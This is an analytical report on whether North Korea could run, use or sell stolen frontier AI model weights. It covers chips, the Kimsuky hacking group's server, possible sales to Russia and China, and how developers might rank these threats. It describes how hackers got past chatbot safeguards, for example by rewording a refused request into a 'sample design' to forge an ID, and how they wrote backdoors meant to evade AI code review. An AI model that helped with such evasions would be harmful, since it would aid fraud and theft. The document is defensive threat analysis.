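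A closed model may be several times larger than Mistral's. If it were five times larger, a dozen hackers would need five servers instead of one. Servers like these have typically cost around $300,000 each, so even the 130 in the fourth row would cost about $39 million, or roughly 1 percent of the Binance money that nobody froze. North Korea's difficulty is finding someone to sell it the chips.

The thief would also have to write software to run the model. Free tools can run published models, but a frontier developer uses its own software, so the thief would have to work out the architecture from the weights. Engineers who know the field could probably do that in a few weeks, but a team without such experience might never get the model to produce sensible answers.

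### What North Korea has

There appears to be no public evidence that North Korea owns a server of this kind. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state-funded research body, reported in 2025 that North Korean researchers had used an Nvidia GeForce graphics card, which sanctions should have kept out of the country. GeForce cards are mainly for video games, and older ones typically have 8 gigabytes of memory. It would take 66 of them to hold the 4-bit Mistral model, and moving data between so many cards would make the model run very slowly. The report shows that chips get past the sanctions, but a few game cards are much easier to smuggle than a rack of servers.

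The country's own chip industry can't fill the gap. RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию* quotes the South Korean politician Chung Dong-young as saying that North Korea has three semiconductor plants, whose chips go into local mobile phones. In the same article, the director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University says that sanctions obstruct his field but that research continues.

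North Korea is better supplied with AI researchers. Hyuk Kim's 2024 study *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, shared by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, traces the country's AI work back to the 1990s. North Korean researchers have used AI to forecast air pollution, prepare for droughts, monitor the vibration of hydroelectric turbines and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, check whether people were wearing masks properly. Some of their work concerned wargaming and surveillance, and until recently they were publishing with foreign scholars.

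Hyuk Kim's survey includes a 2021 study of how to arrange fuel in a nuclear reactor. The study used a genetic algorithm, a method that tries many arrangements, keeps the best and combines them into new ones. Its fuel layouts resemble those of a standard 1,000-megawatt reactor. This kind of work needs reactor expertise and a decent computer, whereas expertise is no use for a large language model without the right chips. The survey also dates from January 2024, so it contains little about language models.

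The clearest sign of North Korea's interest in language models is Fountain of Wisdom, a chatbot that answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. Kim Il Sung University and a smartphone company displayed it at a technology exhibition in Pyongyang between 19 and 30 October 2026. According to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, 38 North studied state television's footage and thinks the chatbot's makers probably started from an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, although it was labelled on a banner as North Korea's own. 38 North also notes that some open models run on modest PCs, and that the lack of large data centres could hold back more advanced ones.

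Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* is more cautious about the model's origin. It lists several possibilities, including a model that North Korea trained itself, and suggests that Chinese companies may have helped. In each case, running the chatbot at an exhibition stand would not require much hardware.

The chatbot's restrictions show what the government wants from such a service. A separate program screens each question before it reaches the model, and a notice on the screen bans "socio-political content" and "uncultured questions". A frontier American model contains a great deal of information about North Korean politics that the government would not want its students to read, so a small, tightly controlled model is safer for public use. The fourth row of the table is therefore the least likely use of a stolen model, whatever chips North Korea gets.

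Other reports also suggest practical aims. The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI* reports that the university's AI institute aims to use GPT technology "to even replace people's intellectual labor". NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT* argues that the government sees AI mainly as a tool for national development.

### Kimsuky's server

Kimsuky's local models are the best evidence that North Korean hackers can run AI themselves. Genians found them during a months-long study of a server the group used to control infected computers. The server held the pair of key files that Ollama, one of the programs on it, creates the first time it is started, so someone had run it. Another program, GPT4All, had created a database for searching the user's documents, so the hackers had at least tried to connect a model to files they held. They had also collected Whisper,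 OpenAI's free speech-recognition model, and a Korean guide to extracting text from recordings.

The software libraries the North Koreans collected included some that speed up a model on Nvidia cards. This suggests they had such cards or hoped to get them, though anyone can download the libraries without owning a card.

They had saved Korean blog posts with titles like beginners' tutorials, on topics such as running a language model from C#. Genians found no training data and no sign that they had trained or adapted a model, and it describes them as being at the stage of researching and learning. The three programs it found for running models are all ones that hobbyists install on home computers. People at this stage would struggle to split a closed model of a trillion weights across eight accelerators, though more skilled colleagues might help them.

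*The Offline Turn*, by the analyst cyberwarrior76, describes Research Center 227, an AI unit that reportedly opened in Pyongyang in March 2025 with about 90 computer specialists. The unit is said to develop AI tools for the hacking groups, including tools that automatically find ways to exploit flaws. If North Korea ever obtained frontier weights, this unit would be an obvious place to send them. But the reports come mainly from one security company and one news outlet with sources inside North Korea, and nobody has linked the unit to a particular attack.

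### Renting the chips

North Korea could run a stolen model on rented servers. Its hacking group Andariel has already rented servers with ransom money, and thousands of the country's IT workers live abroad under false names. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs about $210,000 a year. Two remote workers earn more than that at the $9,400 a month implied by US prosecutors' figures. A front company could pay this without attracting attention.

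The hackers could also run the model on someone else's account. Stykas judged that the hackers he watched could have taken control of servers or cloud accounts at 700 to 800 companies. A server with eight accelerators would show up on the victim's monthly bill, so the access would probably last weeks rather than years.

If the hackers rented computers, the weights would sit on someone else's machine, where police or the developer might find them, and the hackers would lose some of the secrecy that made stolen weights attractive. Hyuk Kim recommends making scholars more aware of the sanctions risk in cloud computing services, which suggests that outsiders were already worried about such rentals in 2024. Renting from a company in a country that ignores American requests would be safer.

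The first two rows of the table are therefore realistic. North Korea could almost certainly find enough chips for a dozen hackers to use a stolen model, and probably enough for the light training that would remove its safeguards. A service for hundreds of users would be harder to hide and to supply, but possible with foreign help. Retraining a frontier model is beyond anything outsiders have seen North Korea do.

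### What American services already give the hackers

North Korean hackers can use good AI models without stealing them. Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* describes HexagonalRodent, a group that Expel considers an offshoot of North Korea's fake remote workers. The group sends fake job tests to programmers who work with cryptocurrency. It used Anima, an AI design tool, to make websites for its fake employers, wrote malware with the AI code editor Cursor, and asked ChatGPT for help with problems such as recovering passwords.

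In the first three months of 2026, the group copied data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 infected computers. The wallets held up to $12 million, but Expel could not confirm how much the group stole, because physical keys may have protected some wallets (Infobae, *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar*, 2026). Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, said that few of the IT workers North Korea sends abroad are highly skilled and that AI lets the others run successful campaigns.

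The group also used American models to inspect its own coding tests. Some of its intended victims had asked an AI model to check the test, and the model had found the backdoor. Hutchins thinks the hackers were trying to write backdoors that a model would miss. This requires access to the models the victims use, which a stolen older model would not provide.

Expel notified both companies. Cursor blocked the accounts and internet addresses involved. OpenAI said that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT and that its safety systems had redirected openly malicious requests. Neither company indicated that its safeguards had stopped the campaign.

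Hackers can also get around a chatbot's safeguards by rewording a request. cyberwarrior76 recounts that in 2025 Kimsuky used ChatGPT to make a forged South Korean military identity card. When the chatbot would not copy a government document, the hackers asked for a sample design. North Koreans have also kept using chatbots despite bans. In January 2025, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*, Google reported that they were using its Gemini chatbot to seek information on the South Korean military and to steal cryptocurrency. Microsoft and OpenAI had first publicly described Kimsuky's use of language models a year earlier, and OpenAI removed more North Korean accounts in February 2025.

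cyberwarrior76 reads Kimsuky's local models as a direct response to these bans, and The Next Web calls staying off commercial services the group's whole strategy. Genians' own evidence makes that too strong. The hackers' keystrokes show one of them typing a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software. He translated it into English with Google Translate and then pasted it into ChatGPT. People who had given up on American services would not have done this. More likely, they used whichever model was most convenient and wanted a local one for documents they couldn't show to an outside company.

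Microsoft's ranking of North Korean groups by their use of AI, published on 29 October 2026, covers a broader range of hackers. OKDIARIO's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* lists its four stages as emerging, expanding, accelerating and operational. Microsoft placed three of the eight groups in the operational stage, where AI is part of daily work. One is Jade Sleet, which American and Japanese investigators treat as the same group as TraderTraitor, according to Segye Ilbo. Four groups were in the accelerating stage, and Emerald Sleet, roughly the same as Kimsuky, came last, in the expanding stage.

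The one group known to run its own models ranks lowest, probably because Microsoft sees what passes through its services and its customers' computers, and a model on the hackers' own server leaves few traces there. The ranking may therefore understate the use of local models by all eight groups.

The examples behind the ranking are mostly about volume. Between 8 and 12 June, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for a fake blockchain company, then for two more. Onyx Sleet, Microsoft's name for Andariel, made more than 100 bait documents for South Korean readers in August and September, dozens of them within minutes. Infobae reports that Onyx Sleet and another group also use ARTEX, an open-source AI program that tests a network's defences by attacking it. Microsoft says people still direct all these operations. In an earlier post, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), Microsoft found that most malicious use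 of AI was to produce text, code or media.

A stolen model would help little with tasks like these, since a free model can write a job advertisement and ChatGPT will help with code that looks harmless.

### How long a stolen model would stay ahead

A stolen model is worth having only while it is better than free open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. If North Korea stole a model on the day of its release, it would therefore have about half a year before a free model could do the same work, and longer if it stole the model before release.

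This makes it possible to estimate how useful the model would have to be. The hackers give up other income while they steal it, the attempt may fail, and any gain ends when free models catch up:

Extra income needed per month = income given up ÷ (chance of success × months of lead)

The earlier comparison started with a team that could expect to keep $15 million a month from robbing exchanges. That team would give up $75 million if it spent five months on a campaign against a developer instead. The table assumes a six-month lead.

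| How the hackers get the weights | Income given up | Chance of success | Extra income needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-month campaign, poor odds | $75 million | 10 percent | $125 million |
| Five-month campaign, good odds | $75 million | 30 percent | $42 million |
| Two weeks' work after a lucky infection | $7.5 million | 10 percent | $12.5 million |

The Bybit and KelpDAO thefts brought TraderTraitor about $75 million a month over two years. If it kept half, that was $37.5 million a month. Recorded Future's guess of a 20 to 30 percent gain in productivity would add $7.5 million to $11 million a month. That is far too little to cover the cost of a deliberate campaign, and slightly too little even after a lucky infection. Counting the Binance theft doesn't change the comparison much, because it raises what the hackers earn and what they give up by about the same factor.

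The gain from stealing a model would also be smaller than 20 to 30 percent, because the hackers already get part of that improvement from the models they use. However, the calculation leaves out espionage, which has no price, and the backlog of unlaundered cryptocurrency, which reduces the value of a team's time.

### A model that finds flaws on its own

The gains described so far come from making hackers somewhat faster, but the people most worried about theft have a different kind of gain in mind. OpenAI now rates its most capable models Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, meant for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without a person's help. Safeguards keep ordinary customers from using those abilities, and tricks for getting around them, such as asking for a sample design, are less likely to work when the developer is watching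 for them. A thief who removed the safeguards could use all of the model's hacking abilities.

Cryptocurrency is an unusually good target for such a model. Many services that lend or exchange coins run on smart contracts, which are programs that hold the coins and move them according to fixed rules. Anyone can inspect a contract's compiled code on the public ledger, and many developers also publish the readable source. If the rules contain a mistake, a thief can send the contract an instruction that its author didn't foresee and take the coins without deceiving anyone. Some contracts can't be altered once they are on the ledger, so the author may be unable to fix a mistake once it is found.

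In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), researchers working with Anthropic tested AI models on contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned how those thefts worked. On a simulated copy of the blockchain, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced attacks that would have taken a total of $4.6 million. The researchers then tried Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 for this cost $3,476.

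A profit of about $200 would not tempt TraderTraitor, but the models in this test were about a year old by late 2026, and the newest ones are far better at hacking. The test on new contracts also covered whatever had recently appeared, whereas a thief would search the services that hold the most money. Those services pay experts to look for mistakes, so a search there would usually find nothing but would occasionally find a very valuable flaw. By the table's figures, one extra theft a month as large as KelpDAO's, with half of the money kept, would bring in $146 million a month and justify even the campaign with poor odds.

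Whether North Korea could gain from a stolen model depends on who else has it. If customers can use the model freely, cryptocurrency services will soon fix the flaws that are easy to find, or rival thieves will exploit them. A stolen copy is most valuable when the developer has given only a few defenders access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. North Korea would then have months in which most cryptocurrency services could not check their code with an equally capable model. Restricting a model to protect the public therefore also makes a leak more harmful.

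A model that finds mistakes in contracts would not help with the main method behind North Korea's most lucrative thefts. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor's "bread and butter is the human part", meaning that it picks out an employee with high-level access and pursues them with job offers. Carlsen also thinks the group's new techniques suggest that it uses AI heavily. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that other experts suspect heavy AI use in the Binance theft too, but nobody has confirmed it. The only AI tool mentioned in Binance's own account belonged to Binance.

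A group that can take $6 billion this way has little need of a better method. If TraderTraitor really has only a dozen members, it is short of people, because each large theft takes months of patient work on a few employees. A model that could do this work by itself on dozens of targets at once might be more useful to the group than one that reads contracts. Such a model would have to be good at deceiving engineers over several months, which none of the published tests measure, and Microsoft has seen no North Korean operation that runs without people. Free models will also get better at this work, so the advantage of a stolen model would again last only months.

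North Korea could run a stolen model for a small group of hackers, who would also gain the most from it. The model would help only slightly with most of their current work, unless it had hacking abilities that its developer withholds from the public. North Korea therefore has more reason to steal a model each time developers build one they consider too dangerous to release.

### Evidence to look for

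Repeating the Anthropic researchers' test on the services that hold the most money, with both a restricted model without safeguards and the best open-weight model, could settle much of the question about cryptocurrency. If the two found roughly the same flaws, North Korea could get nearly everything it wants by downloading the open-weight model. If the restricted model found several flaws worth tens of millions of dollars and the open-weight model found none, stealing the restricted model would pay for itself. The developers could run this test privately and warn the services, though they might not want to publish how large the difference was.

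Genians may already hold useful evidence about the hardware available to Kimsuky. The GPT4All folder on Kimsuky's server contained a file listing the AI models that the program used and managed, but Genians' description of the file does not name them. Small models that run on a laptop would be consistent with hackers who are still learning. A model with hundreds of billions of weights would mean that the group had access to an AI server, and whoever found that server could learn whether North Korea owned or rented it.

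A rental company that discovered a North Korean customer could report how many accelerators the customer had used and for how long. Steady use of eight or sixteen accelerators would suggest a team running a large model for its own use. Running two hundred or more day and night for weeks would suggest training, which nobody has yet seen a North Korean group do.

If North Korean groups stopped appearing in the reports that OpenAI, Google and others publish about banned accounts, while their attacks kept improving, they would probably have found free local models good enough to replace American ones. That would weaken the case for stealing weights. If they kept opening new accounts after every ban, free models would evidently still lack something they wanted.

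## Whether Russia or China would buy or be given stolen weights

North Korea could run a stolen frontier model for a small group of hackers, but a government with more chips and researchers might get more out of it. If that government paid well, or offered something North Korea badly wanted, stealing weights could make sense even for hackers who had no use for them.

A buyer would have to lack the model, have the chips to run it, trust North Korea enough to believe the file is genuine, and accept the political trouble if the theft came to light. Nearly all of these conditions also apply to a gift, because a file that the recipient can't run or doesn't trust is useless. Russia and China are the obvious candidates. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026), they are North Korea's largest trading partners, and both oppose the sanctions against it.

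### What North Korea has sold before

North Korea has sold dangerous technology for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran-North Korea-Syria Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Cooperation* (2016) describes how North Korea developed its version of the Scud B, a missile with a range of 300 kilometres, from examples it got from Egypt in the 1980s, and then exported it. It sold Scuds and the technology for making them to Iran and Syria. In 2006 an Iranian commander admitted to the purchases but said that his engineers could now design all the parts. Other customers stopped buying, partly because the United States pressed them to.

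North Korea's help to Syria went beyond missiles. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the eastern Syrian desert. The following April, the US government said in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that the building had been a secret nuclear reactor and that it was convinced North Korea had helped Syria's nuclear work. Intelligence officials gave reporters their evidence the same day in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Photographs from inside the building showed a type of reactor that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years. Senior staff from North Korea's reactor site had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001.

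The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had worked together on nuclear matters for a decade. When Israel attacked, they had only medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build this particular reactor, though later events raised it. They believed that Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons, but had low confidence in this because they had not found the other parts of a weapons programme. Syria denied everything, but in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

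When a reporter at the briefing asked what North Korea wanted from the deal, two officials both answered "Cash." They had considered and rejected the idea that the reactor was secretly meant to supply North Korea with plutonium.

So North Korea has probably helped another country towards a nuclear weapon for money, and it is hard to believe it would have scruples about selling a language model. But it was selling something its own engineers knew how to build. Another reporter at the briefing pointed out that the reactor's basic design had long been public, and asked whether Syria could have managed without North Korean help. The officials insisted that the cooperation had been long and detailed. If they were right, Syria was paying more for experienced people than for drawings. North Korea would have no such experience to offer with stolen weights. The buyer's engineers would probably understand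 the model better than the thieves did, and would have to get it working themselves.

In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the US director of national intelligence, said North Korea was less likely to sell a bomb, or the material for one, than nuclear technology. In remarks quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he reasoned that North Korea needed its small stock of material for itself, and that if material it sold was used in an attack, the United States might trace it and destroy the regime. He thought a sale would become more tempting if the stock grew or the country faced an extreme economic crisis.

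By Blair's reasoning, weights should be easier to sell than plutonium. The seller keeps a copy, and the United States would be unlikely to go to war over a stolen model unless someone had used it to do something terrible. The developer might recognise its model and trace the theft, though. North Korea is also far from the kind of crisis Blair had in mind. Its hackers steal billions of dollars of cryptocurrency, and ISW reports that its monthly trade with China reached an eight-year high in April 2026.

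Kim could also benefit from stolen weights without selling them. Daniel Russel, formerly the State Department's senior official for East Asia, argues in *Future Scenarios* (2019) that Kim can gain leverage by threatening to spread nuclear technology, and that North Korea's help with Syria's reactor makes the threat credible. Kim could similarly threaten to give a frontier model to Russia. But he would have to admit to the theft, and the threat would lose its force within months as free models caught up.

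### What Russia and North Korea trade

North Korea now has a much closer partner than it had when it was selling Scuds. In June 2024 it signed a strategic partnership treaty with Russia, in which each country promised to help defend the other. According to ISW, it sent about 15,000 infantry, mine-clearers and construction workers to Russia's Kursk region from late October 2024, and around 10,000 were still in Russia in August 2026. That month Ukrainian military intelligence said a North Korean missile unit had begun to arrive with 120 ballistic missiles and six launchers. President Zelensky said North Korea was preparing to send another 30,000 to 50,000 people. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such claims, but they fit what North Korea had already done.

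ISW expects North Korea to use its contributions to Russia's war to ask for more economic and military help, and thinks North Korea's plans for spy satellites and large warships would benefit most. North Korea can already ask for this help in exchange for missiles and soldiers, which Russia needs, so a stolen AI model would not add much to its offer. But North Korea would give up almost nothing by including a copy in a larger deal, so a gift or an added incentive seems more likely than a cash sale.

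The known AI cooperation between North Korea and Russia mostly involves North Koreans going to Russia to learn. In a 2025 interview relayed by The Moscow Times, Kim Kwang Hyok, director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said that North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia. These exchanges would give the two countries' AI researchers a way to discuss a stolen model, but nothing in the interview suggests that North Korea has anything to teach the Russians.

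North Korea has also stolen from Russia. *Comrades in Arms*, by Hegel and Milenkoski of the security firm SentinelOne, describes a break-in at NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian company that makes missiles and military spacecraft. They discovered it while studying a leaked collection of the company's emails. In May 2022 the company's IT staff had noticed their email server exchanging data with unfamiliar machines and found a suspicious file on several internal systems. Hegel and Milenkoski attribute the attack on the email server to a North Korean group called ScarCruft, and identify the file as a backdoor used by Lazarus, another North Korean group. They could not tell whether the two groups were cooperating or whether their superiors had given both the same target.

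There is strong evidence that North Korean hackers broke into a Russian missile maker, but nobody has shown what, if anything, they took. Reuters' *North Korean hackers 'breach top Russian missile maker'* reports that they had access for at least five months, and that Reuters could not determine whether they had copied any data.

Because of this case, a Russian intelligence officer who was offered a North Korean file might suspect that the file or the software that came with it contained a backdoor, and would want to run it only on computers with no outside connection. But the break-in did not stop the two governments from becoming allies. Russia signed the treaty less than a year after Reuters published its story, so it either did not believe the story or did not consider the spying serious enough for a dispute. The case is therefore a reason for Russia to be careful with a stolen model,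 but only a weak reason to refuse one.

### Whether the hackers already cooperate

Stolen weights would be easier to transfer to Russia if Russian and North Korean hackers already worked together, since the thieves would already have contacts there. The main evidence that they do comes from *Alliances of convenience* (2025), by the security company Gen. Gen tracks the servers used by Gamaredon, a group that spies on Ukraine for Russia's security service, the FSB. On 24 July 2025, Gen's system blocked one of these servers. Four days later, Gen found the same internet address hosting malware that the North Korean group Lazarus uses in fake job interviews, with the files arranged as on earlier Lazarus servers.

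Gen has moderate confidence that the groups were cooperating, and says this would be the first known case of Russian and North Korean hackers doing so. It also acknowledges that the address might belong to a proxy or VPN, which many unrelated customers can use at once.

Hegel and Milenkoski found a similar overlap but drew the opposite conclusion. One of the internet addresses used in the attack on the missile maker had belonged two years earlier to a group associated with Palestinian interests. They judged the two uses unrelated because hackers of all kinds rent servers from the same disreputable companies. The overlap in Gen's case is much harder to explain as coincidence because the uses were only four days apart. But North Korean hackers use a lot of Russian addresses. Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations* identifies several ranges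 of Russian addresses, hidden behind VPNs, proxies and rented servers, that were used in campaigns by the group CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima. Hackers who rely so heavily on such services will sometimes share an address with Russian spies by accident.

Even if Gen is right, lending a server is a small favour. It would show that hackers on the two sides can contact each other, but not that their governments trade what they steal.

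There is better evidence of North Korean hackers passing access to a network on to criminals. In September 2024 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, helped a client after the Play ransomware gang encrypted its files. Unit 42 found that the North Korean group Andariel had entered the client's network in May through a stolen user account and stayed until early September. Then someone Unit 42 could not identify came in through the same account, removed the security software and prepared the network for the ransomware. Andariel's server went offline on the day of the attack.

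Unit 42 has moderate confidence that Andariel and Play cooperated. Andariel may have worked for the gang in return for a share of the ransom, or sold it access to the network. Play says it does not let outsiders use its ransomware, and if that is true, a sale is more likely.

In 2026 the South Korean security company AhnLab found a similar connection between Lazarus and a newer gang, Gunra. The Record's *North Korea's Lazarus Group sharing tools with ransomware hackers* (2026) reports that both attacked South Korean organisations using the same software flaws, servers and cryptographic key. Lazarus installed spying tools, while Gunra encrypted files and demanded money. AhnLab did not determine whether they were one group, partners, or a seller and a buyer of access. If Lazarus was the supplier, it gave away or sold tools it still needed for its own spying, which suggests secrecy would not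 always stop it from sharing.

These cases, which involve network access and hacking tools, are the closest North Korean hackers are known to have come to selling what they steal. Neither Unit 42 nor The Record describes any sale of AI technology. OODA Loop's *The DPRK Threat Brief* mentions theft and resale of sensitive technology only as something North Korea's spying might develop into. A secret sale to a government might never become public, but there is also no publicly known theft of weights that could have supplied one.

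China is closer to the hackers than Russia is in one respect, because many of them work there. *Hand and Glove* (2025), from SWP, a German research institute that advises the government on foreign policy, explains that hacking from inside North Korea is fairly easy to trace, so its groups have moved to China and Southeast Asia. They also depend on Chinese intermediaries to launder much of their cryptocurrency. If Chinese security officers learned that a team in a Chinese city had copied a frontier model, they could probably demand a copy in return for leaving the team alone, though this is a guess.

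### What Russia would gain

Russia has no frontier AI developer, so it would gain more capability from a stolen model than China would. However, it has few chips. The Moscow Times cites a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow as saying that Russia cannot supply the chips needed for advanced AI research because it relies on imports. Trend Micro's *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* (2026) lists the "grey market", meaning resellers not authorised by the manufacturers, as a source of Russia's AI hardware.

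Russia's spies could use a frontier model despite a shortage that prevents the country from training one. Each server could handle about 50 conversations with the compressed Mistral model, so 20 servers could support 1,000 people at once. Those servers would cost about $6 million, a small sum for a major intelligence service. Russia could not offer the model to its whole population, but it would have little reason to offer a stolen model to the public.

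Russia's bigger reason not to pay is that it can download Chinese open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which lag the best closed models by only months. It also has its own hackers, who probably carried out the SolarWinds attack, so a Russian service willing to pay $100 million for a frontier model could spend the money on its own attempt.

Political consequences would probably not deter Russia. It is at war and already under heavy sanctions, and its intelligence services have worked with wanted criminals for years. According to SWP, in 2014 the FSB used a hacker on the FBI's most-wanted list to break into Yahoo and steal the login details of at least 500 million accounts.

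Russia might find access to a developer more attractive than the weights. SWP describes a hacking unit in Russian military intelligence that buys stolen login details on criminal markets and uses them to enter defence companies, ministries and technology firms. North Korean hackers collect such details in bulk, and Andariel may already have sold access to Play. If they sold the login of an engineer at a frontier developer, North Korea would earn far less than it would for the weights, but it would skip the hardest part of the work, and the Russians would decide whether to try to steal the weights. The Russians might not know who the seller was. Selling a login would require less change to what both sides already do than any other way North Korea could help Russia get a frontier model.

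### What China would gain

According to Trend Micro, China has its own AI hardware from Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, so it could easily run a stolen model. Chinese companies would gain less from one, since their own models are only months behind the frontier. They can also catch up through distillation, which American developers accuse some of them of using to copy abilities from American models.

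China would also be more likely to commission a theft than to buy stolen weights from North Korea, because its Ministry of State Security can hire hackers directly. According to SWP, the ministry gives work to more than 100 private hacking companies. In April 2020 a researcher at one of them, Sichuan Silence, used a previously unknown flaw to attack 81,000 firewalls and get into the organisations they protected.

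Selling weights to China would bring in a modest amount of money compared with the two countries' existing trade. According to ISW's figures, North Korea sold China $75 million of tungsten in the first four months of 2026. At that rate, a $100 million sale of weights would equal about five months of tungsten exports, whereas North Korea can sell tungsten again next year.

A Chinese buyer would still have one good reason to deal with North Korea. If the developer discovered the break-in, investigators would find North Korean malware and blame North Korea, which already has little to lose. Avoiding blame would matter to the Chinese government, which has much more trade with the United States at stake than Russia does. SWP says that the ministry uses contractors partly to keep its distance from hacking, and that some of them commit crimes for profit on the side. One of these contractors could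 buy the weights privately and offer them to a Chinese AI company without asking the ministry. The company would have to hide the model's origin from its staff, its investors and the developer.

### When someone might pay

Most of these objections are weaker for an unreleased model. The buyer cannot rent it or wait a few weeks for a published equivalent, and the gap between it and the best free model is larger.

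An unreleased model would also be easier to authenticate. A seller would normally prove he had the weights by letting the buyer question the model. If the model were already on sale, a seller without the weights could pass the questions to an ordinary paid account and relay the answers, and the buyer might never find out. But if the answers were clearly better than any public model could give, the buyer would know that the seller had access to an unreleased model, though perhaps only through a stolen login.

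A model that speeds up AI research would be worth the most to a company that does a lot of it. Suppose a Chinese developer spends $2 billion a year on research, and a stolen model makes that research 10 percent more productive than its own models do for six months. The gain would be worth $100 million, the same as the informal guess at the price. If the developer spent $10 billion a year, the gain would be $500 million. Russia has far less AI research to speed up, so it would be a poor customer for this kind of model, though perhaps a good one for a model that finds software flaws.

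Stolen weights would lose value while the two sides negotiated. If a stolen model stays ahead for six months and a deal takes two months, a third of its useful life is gone before the buyer starts. North Korea's nuclear cooperation with Syria moved slowly, probably beginning in 1997, four years before construction of the reactor started. A sale to Russia could go faster because the two governments now talk frequently. A buyer who cared about having a lead would also want North Korea to promise not to sell the weights to anyone else, but could not enforce that promise.

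The comparison with cryptocurrency theft began by valuing weights at $1.8 million per month of work, assuming that the thieves would certainly find a buyer. For a released model, one chance in 20 of finding a government that would pay $100 million seems generous, and would reduce the figure to $90,000. For an unreleased model with unusual abilities, the chance is perhaps one in four, which gives $450,000. At those odds, the price would have to reach about $3.3 billion to match the $15 million a month from robbing exchanges, and nobody is likely to pay that for a few months' lead. These odds are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a lot for a possible sale to be a good reason to attack a frontier developer.

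A sale, or a gift to Russia, is more plausible if the hackers already have the weights or a login that could lead to them, even if neither was the reason for the theft. To decide on a sale, they would then only have to compare the price with the trouble of finding a buyer.

### Signs of a transfer

Cryptocurrency's public ledger might show how ransomware groups pay North Korean hackers. If Play or Gunra paid in cryptocurrency, a company such as TRM Labs might be able to connect their wallets to Andariel's or Lazarus's. A fixed payment shortly before a ransomware attack would suggest that the North Koreans had sold access, while a percentage of the ransom afterwards would suggest that they had worked as partners. If they regularly sold access, a login from an AI company would be much more likely to reach a buyer.

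The company that rented out the server in Gen's case may know whether one customer or two used it. If there was one customer, Russian and North Korean hackers were probably working together. If there were two who had never dealt with each other, they shared the server by accident.

The drawings that North Korean hackers took from two South Korean makers of chip equipment may offer the best test of whether North Korea resells stolen technology to governments. Chinese equipment makers would have an obvious use for them. If the South Korean companies found their designs copied in a Chinese machine, and investigators could rule out a separate Chinese theft, it would mean North Korea had passed the designs to China, as people fear it would do with weights.

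## How AI developers should rank North Korea against China and Russia

A frontier developer's security team must decide how much of its limited budget to spend on defending against North Korea. North Korean hackers infect programmers' computers all over the world, but they probably have little reason to seek out weights and would struggle to sell them. China and Russia could both devote more chips to a stolen model. Which of the three should worry a developer most depends on whether it wants to know who breaks in most often, who is most likely to steal the weights, or who would do the most harm with them.

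### How American intelligence ranks them

In the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and private networks, and Russia a persistent and advanced one. It called North Korea's programme "sophisticated and agile" and said that it concentrates on evading sanctions, stealing money for the military and spying to fill gaps in the weapons programmes. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, named China and Russia together as the most persistent and active threats in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*.

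This ranking covers hacking in general, including attacks on power grids and government networks. The agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and say it wants to overtake the United States by 2030, but they don't mention theft of model weights in their sections on AI and hacking. A developer can use their assessment of each state's hacking ability, but must judge for itself how much each state wants model weights.

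Their remark that North Korea's growing use of insiders "threatens targets with stronger defensive measures" matters more to a developer than the ranking. A company whose network keeps North Korean hackers out can still hire one without knowing it.

The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the intelligence agencies understate the risk from hacking. If so, developers should spend more on security, but this gives them no obvious reason to rank the three states differently.

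### Chinese and Russian operations against AI companies

The evidence against China is mostly about distillation. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his description of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

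The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in February accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might make in a few months, so a single account would be hard to spot. Newsday reports that OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers the same month.

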